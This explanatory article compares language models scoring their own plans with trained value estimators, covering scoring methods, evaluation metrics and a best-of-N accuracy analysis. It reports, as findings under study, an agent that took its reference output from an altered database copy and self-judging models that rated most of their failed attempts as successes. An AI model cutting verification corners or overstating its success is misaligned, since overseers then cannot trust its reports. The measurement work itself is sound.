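# Language models as scorers of their own plans: direct scoring compared with trained value estimators

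## What does it mean for a language model to score its own plans?

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model decides what to do next, such as which link to click on a website, which command to run in a terminal, or where to move in a simulated house. The model writes an action as text, other software carries it out, and the result comes back to the model, usually as more text. Language models generate output partly at random, so the same request can yield several different plans. Many agents use this to generate a few plans for a task and pick one. *Understanding the planning of LLM agents* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls this multi-plan selection. It also warns that when a language model picks the plan, its randomness can make the choice inconsistent, and that its skill at ranking plans was still in doubt.

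A system that chooses between plans usually gives each one a numerical score. One way to do this is direct scoring, which means asking a language model for the score without training it specifically for the task. Another is to train a separate model, called a value estimator, on records of what happened when agents acted in the same environment.

### A box behind a locked door

In the Farama Foundation's *Unlock Pickup*, a small grid world for testing agents, the agent must unlock a door and then pick up a box in another room. It gets a reward of 0 if it fails and 1 − 0.9 × (steps used ÷ steps allowed) if it succeeds, so finishing in fewer steps earns a higher reward. Suppose the limit is 100 steps and the agent can carry only one object at a time, a rule that the instructions leave out. A model then writes three plans for the task.

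| Plan | Actions | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Take the key, unlock the door, walk to the box, pick it up | 19 | 0 (the key still fills the agent's hand) |
| Wasteful | Walk round the whole first room several times, then do as in the good plan | 80 | 0.28 |
| Good | Take the key, unlock the door, walk to the box, put the key down, pick up the box | 20 | 0.82 |

The environment is the grid together with its rules. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning problem as having five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T that gives the next state for any state and action, a starting state s₀, and a set of goal states. A plan is a sequence of actions. It solves the problem if applying T repeatedly from the starting state (s₁ = T(s₀, a₀), s₂ = T(s₁, a₁) and so on) ends in a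 goal state. The carrying rule is part of T. Environment knowledge is mostly knowledge of T, and *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "text world model" for a model that predicts these transitions in words, such as "this page will appear" or "that command will return an error".

The remaining terms come from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the field's key concepts, gives the standard definitions. A policy, written π, is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in a given state; here, the policy is the language model. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions, (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). A plan contains only the actions. The states between them don't exist until the agent acts, so scoring a plan beforehand means predicting those states.

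The value of a state, V(s), is the reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows its policy. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the reward it can expect if it first takes action a and then follows its policy. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy might choose. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, both values are probabilities of success.

These Q-values depend on the policy as well as the state, so a scorer can't estimate an action's value without some idea of how the agent will act afterwards. Suppose the agent is in front of the box after 18 steps, holding the key. Putting the key down has a Q-value of 0.82 if the agent picks up the box next. Trying to pick up the box straight away has a Q-value of 0 if the agent follows the impossible plan blindly to its end. If the agent instead sees that the box is still on the floor, drops the key and then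 picks up the box, the failed attempt adds only one step, and its Q-value is 0.811.

### What the score is for

Chen, White and colleagues (2024) compare three uses of a score in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* The simplest is to draw N complete candidates, score each, and keep the one with the highest score. They call this re-ranking, though it is more commonly known as best-of-N. It can do no better than oracle selection, the choice a perfect scorer would make from the same candidates. An oracle would pick the good plan from the table, but it would fail if the model had written three impossible plans.

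A score can also guide a search before the plan is complete. Chen and colleagues built a tree search that takes the best-scoring unfinished plan and has the model propose next steps for it. The model then completes each extended plan, and the program scores the completions and gives each new step the best score among its completions. The completions take a lot of computation, but their preliminary trials suggested that the models of the time struggled to score unfinished plans without them.

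The last use of the score is deciding when to stop iterative correction, in which the model repeatedly revises its best plan. Chen and colleagues allowed up to ten rounds and stopped early if the score passed 0.99 or had not improved for three consecutive rounds.

These uses require different things from the score. Best-of-N only needs the best plan to score highest, so scores of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 for the three plans work if the good plan got 0.99. A stopping rule depends on the score's absolute value, because with those same scores a threshold of 0.95 would accept the impossible plan.

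### Four jobs under one name

When researchers report that a model "verifies" or "evaluates" its work, they may mean any of four tasks. The first is judging validity. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) gives the definition from classical planning, in which a correct plan is one that the agent can execute from the initial state without violating any precondition, and that ends in a state satisfying the goal. (A precondition is whatever must hold before an action works, such as an empty hand before picking something up.) Checking is mechanical. The checker goes through the actions in order, testing each one's preconditions and updating the state, then tests the goal at the end. The result is yes or no, so the check rejects invalid plans but doesn't distinguish wasteful plans from efficient ones. Aghzal and colleagues complain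 that work on language model planning often overlooks this difference.

Estimating a plan's chance of success gives a probability instead, which is more useful when actions can fail, for example because a door jams or a website times out. A model can also estimate its chance of completing a task without considering a particular plan. In *Blind Spots*, a study of agents that work in a computer terminal, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) had models read a task description and give this estimate, which they call prospective confidence, before taking any action. It may help an agent decide whether to attempt a task or hand it to a stronger model, but the agent can't use it to choose among candidate plans because it is the same for all of them.

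Ranking is the third job, and it needs no probabilities, only a verdict on which plan is better.

The fourth is judging an attempt after seeing its results, which Suvarna and colleagues call outcome verification. The scorer reads the attempt's trajectory, which in a terminal includes exit codes, error messages and test output. They point out that this should, in principle, make an attempt easier to check than a bare answer. In the locked-door example, the trajectory of the impossible plan would show the box still on the floor after the attempt to lift it, so a scorer could reject the attempt without any information about the carrying rule. Trained outcome reward models also score the attempt as a whole, while process reward models score each step.

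Strictly, a language model scores its own plans when it judges their validity, chance of success or ranking before seeing any results. Published experiments don't always fit this definition clearly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had the same model estimate a coding agent's probability of success at several points, given the information available at each. Their "post-execution" reviewer saw the finished code change but could not run any tests, so it still had to predict how the environment would respond, much as a plan scorer does. Perhaps that is why seeing the finished change did not help. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the ability to tell successes from failures went from 0.62 before the attempt to 0.58 after it for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro. With 100 tasks,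 none of these drops is statistically significant. The safer reading is that seeing completed work adds little by itself, and that a scorer gains from seeing the results of running it.

### How to measure a scorer

The basic measure is pairwise accuracy, which Chen and colleagues compute by pairing a correct candidate with a wrong one and counting how often the correct one gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. Kaddour and colleagues report a similar measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure. But their successes and failures come from different tasks, so a model can get a respectable AUROC by scoring easy tasks above hard ones. That ability doesn't help it choose among three plans for the same task. The same caution applies to *Do Large Language Models Know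 What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), which found that most of the models it tested beat chance at predicting which coding tasks they could do.

A false positive is a bad plan that the scorer accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of bad plans it accepts. This rate can be very high even when the model has seen the results. On one task in the terminal study, the small model Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts but then judged 31 of them to be successes, so it accepted at least 30 of the 31 failures. Before starting, it had estimated its chance of success at 18%, which was much closer to the actual rate of 3%.

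A scorer is well calibrated if its predictions match actual success rates, so that about 70% of the plans it rates at 70% succeed. Scorers are usually overconfident, and overconfidence is measured as the average predicted success minus the actual rate. In an experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro reviewers predicted 77% success for agents that succeeded 22% of the time. The Brier score, the average squared distance between prediction and outcome, reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better. Suvarna and colleagues report 0.21 for the large open-weights model GLM-5.2 and 0.30 to 0.40 for two small models on one benchmark. Predicting 50% every time would score 0.25 at worst, so the small models' forecasts were less accurate than a constant guess.

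An overconfident model can still choose the best plan, because raising or lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change their order. When Kaddour and colleagues told GPT-5.2-Codex reviewers to look for bugs, the reviewers' confidence fell by nearly the same amount on good code (0.11) as on bad code (0.12). This improved calibration but did not make the model better at telling good code from bad.

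Regret is the reward of the best candidate minus the reward of the chosen one, so choosing the wasteful plan has a regret of 0.82 − 0.28 = 0.54. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), a study of planners that do not use language, evaluates a planning score by normalised regret, which is scaled so that random choice has a value of 1 and lower is better. A random pick from the table has an average reward of about 0.37 and a regret of about 0.45, so the wasteful plan's normalised regret is about 0.54 / 0.45 = 1.2. This is worse than random choice, although a measure that counted only successes would count the plan as a success.

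The last measure locates a scorer between chance and perfection:

share of the gap recovered = (success with the scorer − success with random choice) ÷ (success with the oracle − success with random choice)

Suvarna and colleagues gave three models the same pools of 32 attempts per task. On the benchmark TBLite, random choice succeeded 42.0% of the time and the oracle 85.0%. GLM-5.2 reached 64.6%, recovering 53% of the gap between them, while the two small models recovered 28% and 31%. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, GLM-5.2 recovered 65% of the gap. Its gain over random choice was about 22 percentage points on both benchmarks. The share was higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1 because the gap was smaller, so it isn't evidence that GLM-5.2 judged better there. All of these figures come from scoring trajectories, so they provide little evidence of how well the same models would score bare plans.

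### Why anyone expects it to work, and why others doubt it

The hope that a language model can score its own plans rests on the observation that checking is often easier than producing. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and moments to check. If language models resemble people in this, a model that writes the good plan only one time in three might still recognise it. There is some support from mathematics. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to frontier problems step by step, and on nearly every problem they judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A checker that approved every step would only have matched the share written correctly. The result suggests that the models checked better than they wrote, which is a weaker claim than that checking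 is easy.

The observation also depends on which problems are chosen as examples. Sudoku is a good puzzle partly because its answers are quick to check, and complexity theorists define the class NP by that property. For other problems, checking can be harder than generating. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, yet no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will. Wei's own counterexample is a novel diet, which takes a sentence to propose and years to test. Stechly and colleagues doubt that the argument applies to language models at all. If a model does something closer to approximate retrieval than to computation, they argue, a task's theoretical difficulty has little bearing on how well the model does it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) also cites documented cases in which models were better at generating than at verifying.

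Much of the dispute over plans is about the transition function, which gives the state that follows each action. The rules of sudoku are known before checking starts, but the agent's instructions leave out the carrying rule, so a checker tracing the impossible plan must predict the state after each action itself. If it predicts, as the proposer did, that an agent with a full hand can pick things up, the trace ends with the box in the agent's hand and the plan passes. Wei notes that checking becomes much easier once someone has prepared an answer key or a set of tests. For a plan, the equivalent would be a reliable account of what the actions do.

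In the website experiments in *Web Agents with World Models* (2024), language models saw a page, an action and two possible next pages, and picked the right next page 54.75% of the time on average, barely better than chance. They chose better among ten candidate actions when they were given the outcome of each. The models tested date from 2024, but *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) still describes the research as showing that models choose the right action far more often when they have access to true outcomes, and that they are unreliable at simulating those outcomes themselves.

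A case from Kaddour and colleagues illustrates the difficulty of scoring one's own plans. The task was to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. Before any code existed, the model estimated a 45% chance of success. The main risk it identified was getting the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the underlying software, without an outside reference to consult. After seeing a tidy, plausible code change, the model raised its estimate to 82%. It still had no outside reference, and the change failed.

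## How does a language model give a plan a score?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Every direct score comes from these probabilities. A program can read the probabilities of the plan's own words, ask the model about the plan and read the probabilities of the possible answers, or have the model write out several answers and count them. A system that uses the same model to propose and evaluate plans needs less outside data and has no second model to maintain, according to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). However, the scores it can get in these ways measure quite different things.

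### The likelihood of the wording

Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, had the models GPT-3 and Codex write plans for household tasks such as "make breakfast" in a simulated home called VirtualHome. They drew several plans per task but ran only one, because trying them all would have meant probing the environment for information the planner shouldn't have. To choose, they kept the plan with the highest mean log-probability:

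score(X) = (1/n) × Σⱼ log p(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

Here the plan X has n tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave a token after reading the task and the plan so far. If a plan has four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the score is −0.28, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.75 per token. Without dividing by n, the score would favour short plans, because each extra token adds another negative logarithm to the sum.

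This number measures how expected the wording is, and its formula doesn't include what happens when the agent acts. In the locked-door example, the impossible plan reads like an ordinary account of fetching something from a locked room, while the good plan includes the unusual step of putting the key down. A model that hasn't learned the carrying rule will probably assign the impossible plan a higher probability.

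The VirtualHome plans had much the same trouble. They often looked sensible to human judges, but only 18% were executable, meaning that the simulator could parse every step and that every step's preconditions held. Huang and colleagues then changed the method to choose one action at a time from the list that the simulator allows, picking the action a with the highest value of

C(â, a) + β × P(â)

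where â is a phrase the model wrote, C is the similarity in meaning between that phrase and the allowed action, P is the mean log-probability from before, and β is a weight. Together with a better-matched example in the prompt, this raised executability to 79%, though human judges found the plans somewhat less correct. The improvement came largely from the list of allowed actions, which is environment knowledge that the likelihood score doesn't contain.

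Likelihood is a more reasonable score when another component has already removed the impossible plans. *Don't Generate, Discriminate* (Gu, Deng and Su, 2022) describes a system in which an ordinary program explores a database of facts and proposes only queries that will run. The language model scores each candidate query c by P(c | u), its probability given the user's request u, so the score only needs to measure how well the query fits the request. With Codex as the scorer and ten labelled examples in the prompt, the system beat all earlier methods on the question-answering dataset GraphQ.

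### Agreement among samples

A program can also draw k plans and score each by how many of the others match it:

score(a) = (number of samples identical to a) / k

Researchers call this self-consistency. It works well for arithmetic, where many lines of reasoning lead to the same number, but poorly for actions. In *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) had a model write commands for the Bash terminal and found that, in 86% of cases, no command won a majority of five samples. Two commands can do the same thing but be written differently, such as "ls -ltr" and "ls -trl".

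They went back to likelihood, scoring each candidate action by the mean or the minimum of its token probabilities, whichever had worked better on a separate set of tasks, and choosing the action with the highest score. With ten samples from the model CodeLlama-34B, this method succeeded 24.6% of the time in the simulated shop WebShop, compared with 18.0% for self-consistency and 16.0% for a single attempt. The success rates, in the same order, were 25.2%, 20.5% and 18.7% in the simulated household ALFWorld, and 30.0%, 28.7% and 27.1% on Bash. The Bash result is weak evidence of any gain because each of its figures varied by two or three points between runs. Asking the model to state its confidence in words did worse on Bash (27.6%) than using the token probabilities.

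Agreement measures how often the model's proposals match. It is a useful score if the model's correct answers match each other and its errors vary. If the model has not learned the carrying rule, it may write the impossible plan ten times out of ten, and that plan then gets a perfect score.

### The probability of "true"

To score the plan itself and not its wording, one can ask the model whether the plan works. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, introduced the standard version of this method, P(True). The model proposes an answer to a question, then reads it back and gives the probability that it is correct. The paper reports encouraging results across a range of tasks, and better results when the model could look at several of its own samples before judging one. The tasks were questions whose answers could be correct without anything happening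 in an environment.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?*, applied the same idea to the actions of agents. Their program shows the model the situation and one candidate action, asks whether it is correct, and computes

score = exp(z_Yes) / (exp(z_Yes) + exp(z_No))

where z_Yes and z_No are the model's raw scores for the tokens "Yes" and "No" before it turns them into probabilities. Leaving every other token out of the sum forces the score onto a scale from 0 to 1. If it were well calibrated, it would be the plan's chance of success, which makes it the closest of these methods to a value in the reinforcement learning sense.

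Calibration can't be taken for granted. With a small model of 2 billion parameters and no further training, the method picked the right function for a request 55% of the time. After training on a broad mix of other decision tasks, the same model got 91%. A harder task was to judge whether any of the available functions could handle the request. On this task, the untrained model was right 16.5% of the time when it judged candidates one at a time, and 83.5% when it saw the options together in one prompt. The two figures add up to 100%, as they would if the model always gave one answer in one format and the opposite answer in the other. Real agents run on far larger models, so these results are weak evidence of how accurate those models would be. They still show that a probability read from a model can reflect the format of the question more than the plan.

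### Ratings

The most familiar request is for a rating, such as a number from 1 to 10. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, made this the guide of a search. One of their tasks was the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4 proposed a next equation, such as 13 − 9 = 4, and then rated the numbers that remained as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" to turn into 24. In their notation the rating v of a partial solution s is a sample from the model,

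v ~ p(v | s)

and because samples vary, they took three ratings per candidate. The prompt encouraged the model to try a few quick continuations and to rule out numbers that were plainly too big or too small. The program kept the five best candidates at each of three steps.

This method solved 74% of the games, while GPT-4 solved 4% when it reasoned straight through. Even an oracle choosing among 100 complete solutions per game would have reached only 49%, so most of the benefit came from dropping bad beginnings early. But arithmetic is unusually well suited to this method, because the model knows all the rules and can work out the result of any step by itself.

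Scoring worked less well on the crossword puzzles in the same work. The program abandoned a partial solution if the model rated any remaining clue "impossible" to fill, and GPT-4 sometimes gave this rating because it didn't recognise a correct word. For example, it treated "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", as a misspelling of "agenda". When Yao and colleagues turned this pruning off, the search performed worse overall, so the ratings were useful on average. But the search without pruning reached the correct solution in four of the 20 puzzles, including three that the search with pruning had failed to solve.

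Long tasks bring a different problem. Language Agent Tree Search, or LATS, scores an unfinished trajectory by a weighted average of a model's rating and the agreement score:

value = λ × rating + (1 − λ) × agreement

with λ between 0 and 1. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *ML-Tool-Bench*, ran it on data-science competitions that take 20 or more tool calls to complete. As the trajectories grew, the ratings became inconsistent, and the search came to prefer failed branches to successful ones. Two alternatives did better. One of them replaced the model's ratings with fixed rewards for stages that a program could check, such as whether the data still had missing values.

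A model can also give several candidates the same rating. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 rated chat answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. Choosing the top-rated of four answers gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that always choosing the best one would have given. The ratings had looked reasonable because their correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 across all prompts, but much of that came from agreement about which prompts had good answers in general. Within a single prompt, the correlation was 0.27.

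A tie doesn't mean that the model has no preference. Suppose it gives one plan a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and another plan a 55% chance of a 5 and a 45% chance of a 3. The most likely rating is 5 for both. The expected rating,

E = Σ v × p(v)

is 4.6 for one and 4.1 for the other. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two ways of reading a judgment of chat answers and found the expected value more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. With ratings from 1 to 9, GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied on 17% of pairs and those of the small model Llama-3.1-8B on 35%. On those tied pairs, the expected rating favoured the better answer about 70% of the time.

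They also found that letting the model reason before it rated often made the ratings worse. Once the model writes out one line of argument, it tends to stick to it, and its probabilities concentrate on one rating. This may not apply to plans, because checking a plan requires working out a chain of consequences, which judging a chat answer rarely does.

### Votes and comparisons

Instead of scoring candidates separately, a program can show them together and ask which is best. In *Tree of Thoughts* the choice s* is again a sample from the model, this time given the whole set S of candidates:

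s* ~ p(s* | S)

Each sample is one vote, and a plan's score is its number of votes. Yao and colleagues used voting for a creative writing task in which GPT-4 had to write four paragraphs ending in four given sentences. It drafted five short plans, voted five times to choose one, wrote five passages from that plan, and voted five times to choose a passage. This is one of the few experiments in which a model chooses a plan before anyone carries it out. Human readers compared the chosen passages with ones GPT-4 wrote from a single plan without voting. They preferred the chosen passages in 41 of 100 cases, preferred the others in 21, and found the rest about equal. But because GPT-4 also voted on the finished passages, the result doesn't show how much the choice of plan contributed.

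Pairwise comparison reduces the question to two candidates. A tournament then scores each candidate by its share of wins:

score(i) = (wins of i) / (comparisons involving i)

When models compare two candidates, they often favour one because of its position, whether first or second. The usual remedy is to ask again with the order reversed, as *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) does when testing how well models judge pairs of trajectories.

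In Landesberg's data, comparing two answers directly recovered 61% of the gap to the oracle, against 21% for rating the same answers separately. Some of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which inflates both figures. Stronger evidence comes from the pairs whose separate ratings had tied even though one answer was better. When asked to compare these directly, GPT-5 almost always picked a winner, and it was right 78.5% of the time. But in a stricter test that compared every pair among four candidates, pairwise judging did worse than separate ratings. Model size also seems to matter. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that GPT-4o judged best in pairs, while smaller models often did better rating one answer at a time.

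Li and colleagues point out that some choices can't be made by scoring each candidate separately. The median of 2, 5 and 8 is 5, but if 8 becomes 1 the median is 2, so no separate scores for 2 and 5 can be right both times. A plan's chance of success doesn't depend on the alternatives, so the case for comparing plans is practical. The impossible and good plans differ only in the step where the agent puts the key down, so a scorer given both can focus on that step. But if it doesn't account for the carrying rule, it may well penalize the step as a waste of time.

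### LLM-as-a-Verifier

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, July 2026) combines several of these ideas in the most developed method of direct scoring. It uses an ordinary language model to score agents' attempts. In the main experiments, the model scores trajectories that other models usually wrote. On the coding benchmarks, for example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the work of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and others. The results therefore show what direct scoring can do when the consequences of actions are visible, and they mostly avoid any bias a model has towards its own output.

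The prompt contains the task, two trajectories and one criterion, and asks for a score from 1 to 20 for each trajectory. The model gives the scores as letters, so that each level is a single token whose probability the program can read. The reward of a trajectory τ on a task x is

R(x, τ) = (1/CK) × Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, τ) × φ(v_g)

The innermost sum is the expected rating from before, where v_g is a score token, p is its probability and φ is its numerical value. The outer sums average this rating over C criteria and K repeats. For coding, the three criteria are whether the trajectory meets the task's requirements, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs contain no signs of failure.

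The program rescales the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and turns the difference between two of them into a preference:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to convert the strengths of two competitors into the probability that one beats the other. With rewards of 0.8 and 0.6, the preference is 0.55. Since the rewards can differ by at most 1, the preference cannot exceed about 0.73, even when one plan gets the highest possible reward and the other the lowest. The preference is therefore better read as a fraction of a win to credit in a tournament than as the probability that the choice is right.

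Comparing all pairs among N candidates takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, or 190 for 20 candidates. The "probabilistic pivot tournament" takes fewer. The program puts the candidates in a random ring and compares each with its neighbours, so that every candidate appears once in each position of the prompt and a preference for one position cancels out on average. The k candidates with the best average become pivots. The program then compares every other candidate with each pivot, and the pivots with one another, and picks the candidate with the highest average preference over all its comparisons. The total is

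N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2

With N = 20 and k = 3, the program makes at most 20 + 51 + 3 = 74 comparisons. The actual number is between 68 and 70, because the program skips pairs it has already compared in the ring. Each comparison takes 24 evaluations at the usual settings of three criteria and eight repeats, so 74 comparisons would take 1,776.

Kwok and colleagues tested the tournament on pools of 20 trajectories per task from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks in a computer terminal. A single attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time. Selection with three pivots raised this to 66.2%. Comparing every pair raised it to 67.4% but took almost three times as many comparisons. The tournament saves few comparisons when the pool is small, and with three candidates the ring already contains every pair.

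### How much each refinement adds

On Terminal-Bench, taking the most likely rating produced ties in 27% of comparisons, while using expected scores produced none. Pairwise accuracy rose from 73.1% with the coarsest scoring to 77.5% with 20 score levels, and from 74.7% with one evaluation to 77.5% with sixteen. Scoring on one criterion gave an accuracy between 75.2% and 76.4%, depending on the criterion, and combining all three gave 78.3%. These gains are modest, and repeating the evaluation can't remove an error that the model makes every time.

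One pair of trajectories shows the effect of breaking ties. The task was to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. One agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results. The other stopped waiting and took its reference output from a copy of the database with added indexes. Its solution failed the hidden test. The scoring model's evaluation mentioned this flaw, but only mildly. Over 100 evaluations on a scale of 1 to 5, ordinary ratings favoured the right trajectory 12 times and tied 88 times, which gives 56% accuracy if ties are decided by coin flip. The expected rating favoured the right trajectory 69 times, or 77 times with 20 levels. Even with 20 levels, it favoured the wrong trajectory 23 times, which ordinary ratings never did. This is a good trade for choosing a candidate, but keeping the ties might be more useful in a system that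 could run a further test whenever two candidates tied.

*Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, including wrongly specified instructions and checks. Some trajectories that count as failures may therefore be sound, and an accuracy of 78% could be slightly too low or too high. Repairing the defects barely changed the benchmark's ranking of agents.

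Outside users can't see the token probabilities of many leading models. To work around this, Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write an analysis of two trajectories, then passed it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose probabilities they could read. One evaluation of this kind was right 80.1% of the time, compared with 74.9% for ratings GPT-5.5 wrote itself.

### What selection gained

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the pool for each task held one attempt each by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. A single attempt succeeded 76.1% of the time on average, selection reached 78.2%, and the oracle would have reached 84.4%. The share of the gap recovered is

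(78.2 − 76.1) / (84.4 − 76.1) = 2.1 / 8.3 ≈ 25%

so selection captured about a quarter of the available gain. A simpler policy of always submitting Claude's attempt would have scored 76.8%, which leaves 1.4 points, or seven tasks, as the benefit of judging the attempts individually.

On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each task, and selecting among them raised success from 83.1% to 86.5%. The oracle would have reached 92.1%, so selection closed about 38% of the gap. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so this is a gain of three tasks. On MedAgentBench, which simulates work with patient records, selection raised success from 70.2% to 73.3%.

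The method did better on finished answers to competition mathematics problems. On problems from the AIME, an American contest, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 90.0%, compared with 83.3% using separate ratings. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software problems, accuracy rose from 23.5% to 33.0%, compared with 29.7% using separate ratings.

### The comparison with trained robot reward models

In one experiment, Kwok and colleagues compared direct scoring with estimators trained for the domain. The scorer receives two videos of a robot attempting the same instruction and picks the attempt that made more progress. The experiment used 500 such pairs from RoboRewardBench.

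| Scorer | Training on robot data | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B, ordinary rating | None | 70.8% |
| TOPReward (Qwen 3.6, probability of "true") | None | 74.7% |
| Robometer-4B | About 1 million comparisons | 78.8% |
| RoboReward-8B | About 45,000 episodes | 81.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, expected score, one evaluation | None | 81.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, expected score, eight evaluations | None | 87.4% |

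The direct scorer did better than RoboReward-8B, but only when its evaluations were repeated. With a single evaluation, the two performed equally well. The direct scorer is also more than four times the size of RoboReward-8B, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Repeated evaluation can also be used with a trained model. When Kwok and colleagues used expected scores and eight repeated evaluations from RoboReward-8B, its average error against human ratings fell from 1.11 to 0.72.

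The untrained rows show how much accuracy depends on how one reads the score. Qwen 3.6's ordinary ratings were right 70.8% of the time, while its expected scores were right 81.5% of the time. The probability of "true" did poorly partly because it rose to almost 1 early in the video and stayed there, even when the attempt later failed.

### Scores before the result is known

The expected score can also track an attempt as it proceeds. In successful attempts on Terminal-Bench, the score rose fairly steadily, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between score and step number. The correlation was 0.77 in failed attempts, so much of the rise seems to reflect work done, whether or not that work is leading to success. Using the score as an extra reward in training helped a robot policy reach the same success rate in about 1.8 times fewer steps, and a mathematics model in about 1.1 times fewer.

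In the experiment closest to plan scoring, the agent proposes several next actions at each step, and the scorer picks one before the agent carries it out. The scorer's input includes the history but not the result of any candidate. Increasing the number of candidates from one to nine raised the success rate from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, a test of agents that deal with users, and from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench. Direct scoring can therefore help before an action's result is known. This is easier than scoring a whole plan, though, because the scorer looks only one action ahead and the result of that action is available before the next choice.

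## How accurate must a scorer be to improve the choice of plan?

A scorer can be wrong quite often and still improve the choice of plan. How much it helps depends on its pairwise accuracy, which comparisons it gets wrong, and how the program uses the scores. This is easiest to calculate for best-of-N when plan quality varies by degrees, as it does between the wasteful and good plans in the locked-door example.

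### From pairwise accuracy to a better plan

Suppose that plans' quality and scores are jointly normal, so each follows a bell curve and a plan's expected quality rises linearly with its score. Both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, and r is the correlation between them, where 0 means the score is useless and 1 means it is perfect.

Now take two plans at random. The difference between their qualities and the difference between their scores are also jointly normal, with the same correlation r. The scorer ranks the pair correctly if both differences have the same sign, and the probability of that is

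pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

An accuracy of 60% therefore corresponds to r = sin(0.1π), or about 0.31.

The gain from selection follows from r. A plan whose score is s standard deviations above average has an expected quality of r × s. The chosen plan has the highest of N scores, so

expected quality of the chosen plan = r × E(N)

where E(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten draws it is about 1.54. A random choice has an expected quality of 0, so the formula also gives the gain over choosing at random.

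| Pairwise accuracy | r | Gain with 10 candidates (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 78% | 0.77 | 1.19 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.46 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.54 |

The 78% row is close to the best accuracy Kwok and colleagues measured, though they measured it on finished attempts. A scorer at 60% gets two in five pairs wrong but still achieves almost a third of a perfect scorer's gain. The first points of accuracy above 50% help the most. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.48, while going from 90% to 100% adds only 0.08.

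By comparison, adding candidates increases the gain slowly. E(N) rises from 1.16 for five candidates to only 2.51 for a hundred, so choosing among five plans with a scorer that is 78% accurate gains 0.90, while choosing among a hundred with one that is 60% accurate gains 0.77.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Picking the plan with the highest score favours good plans, but it also favours plans that the scorer happened to overrate. Suppose each score is the plan's true quality plus independent random noise that varies as much as quality does. Then the correlation r between score and quality is 0.71, and pairwise accuracy is 75%. The scores are spread √2 times as widely as the qualities, so the highest of ten scores averages √2 × 1.54 = 2.18 standard deviations of quality above the mean. The chosen plan's true quality averages only 0.71 × 1.54 = 1.09 above the mean, so half of its apparent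 advantage is noise.

The scorer overrates the plan it chooses, even though it is right on average about a plan picked at random. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse. The overrating grows with the number of candidates. With a hundred, the chosen plan is better than it would be with fewer, but the scorer overrates it by 1.77.

If the amount of noise is known, the correction is simple. In this example, halving each score gives an unbiased estimate of quality. This can change which plans pass a threshold, but not which plan best-of-N picks. If the scorer is less certain about some plans than others, however, the noisier scores need a larger correction, and without it best-of-N will pick those plans more often than it should.

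### Plans that either work or fail

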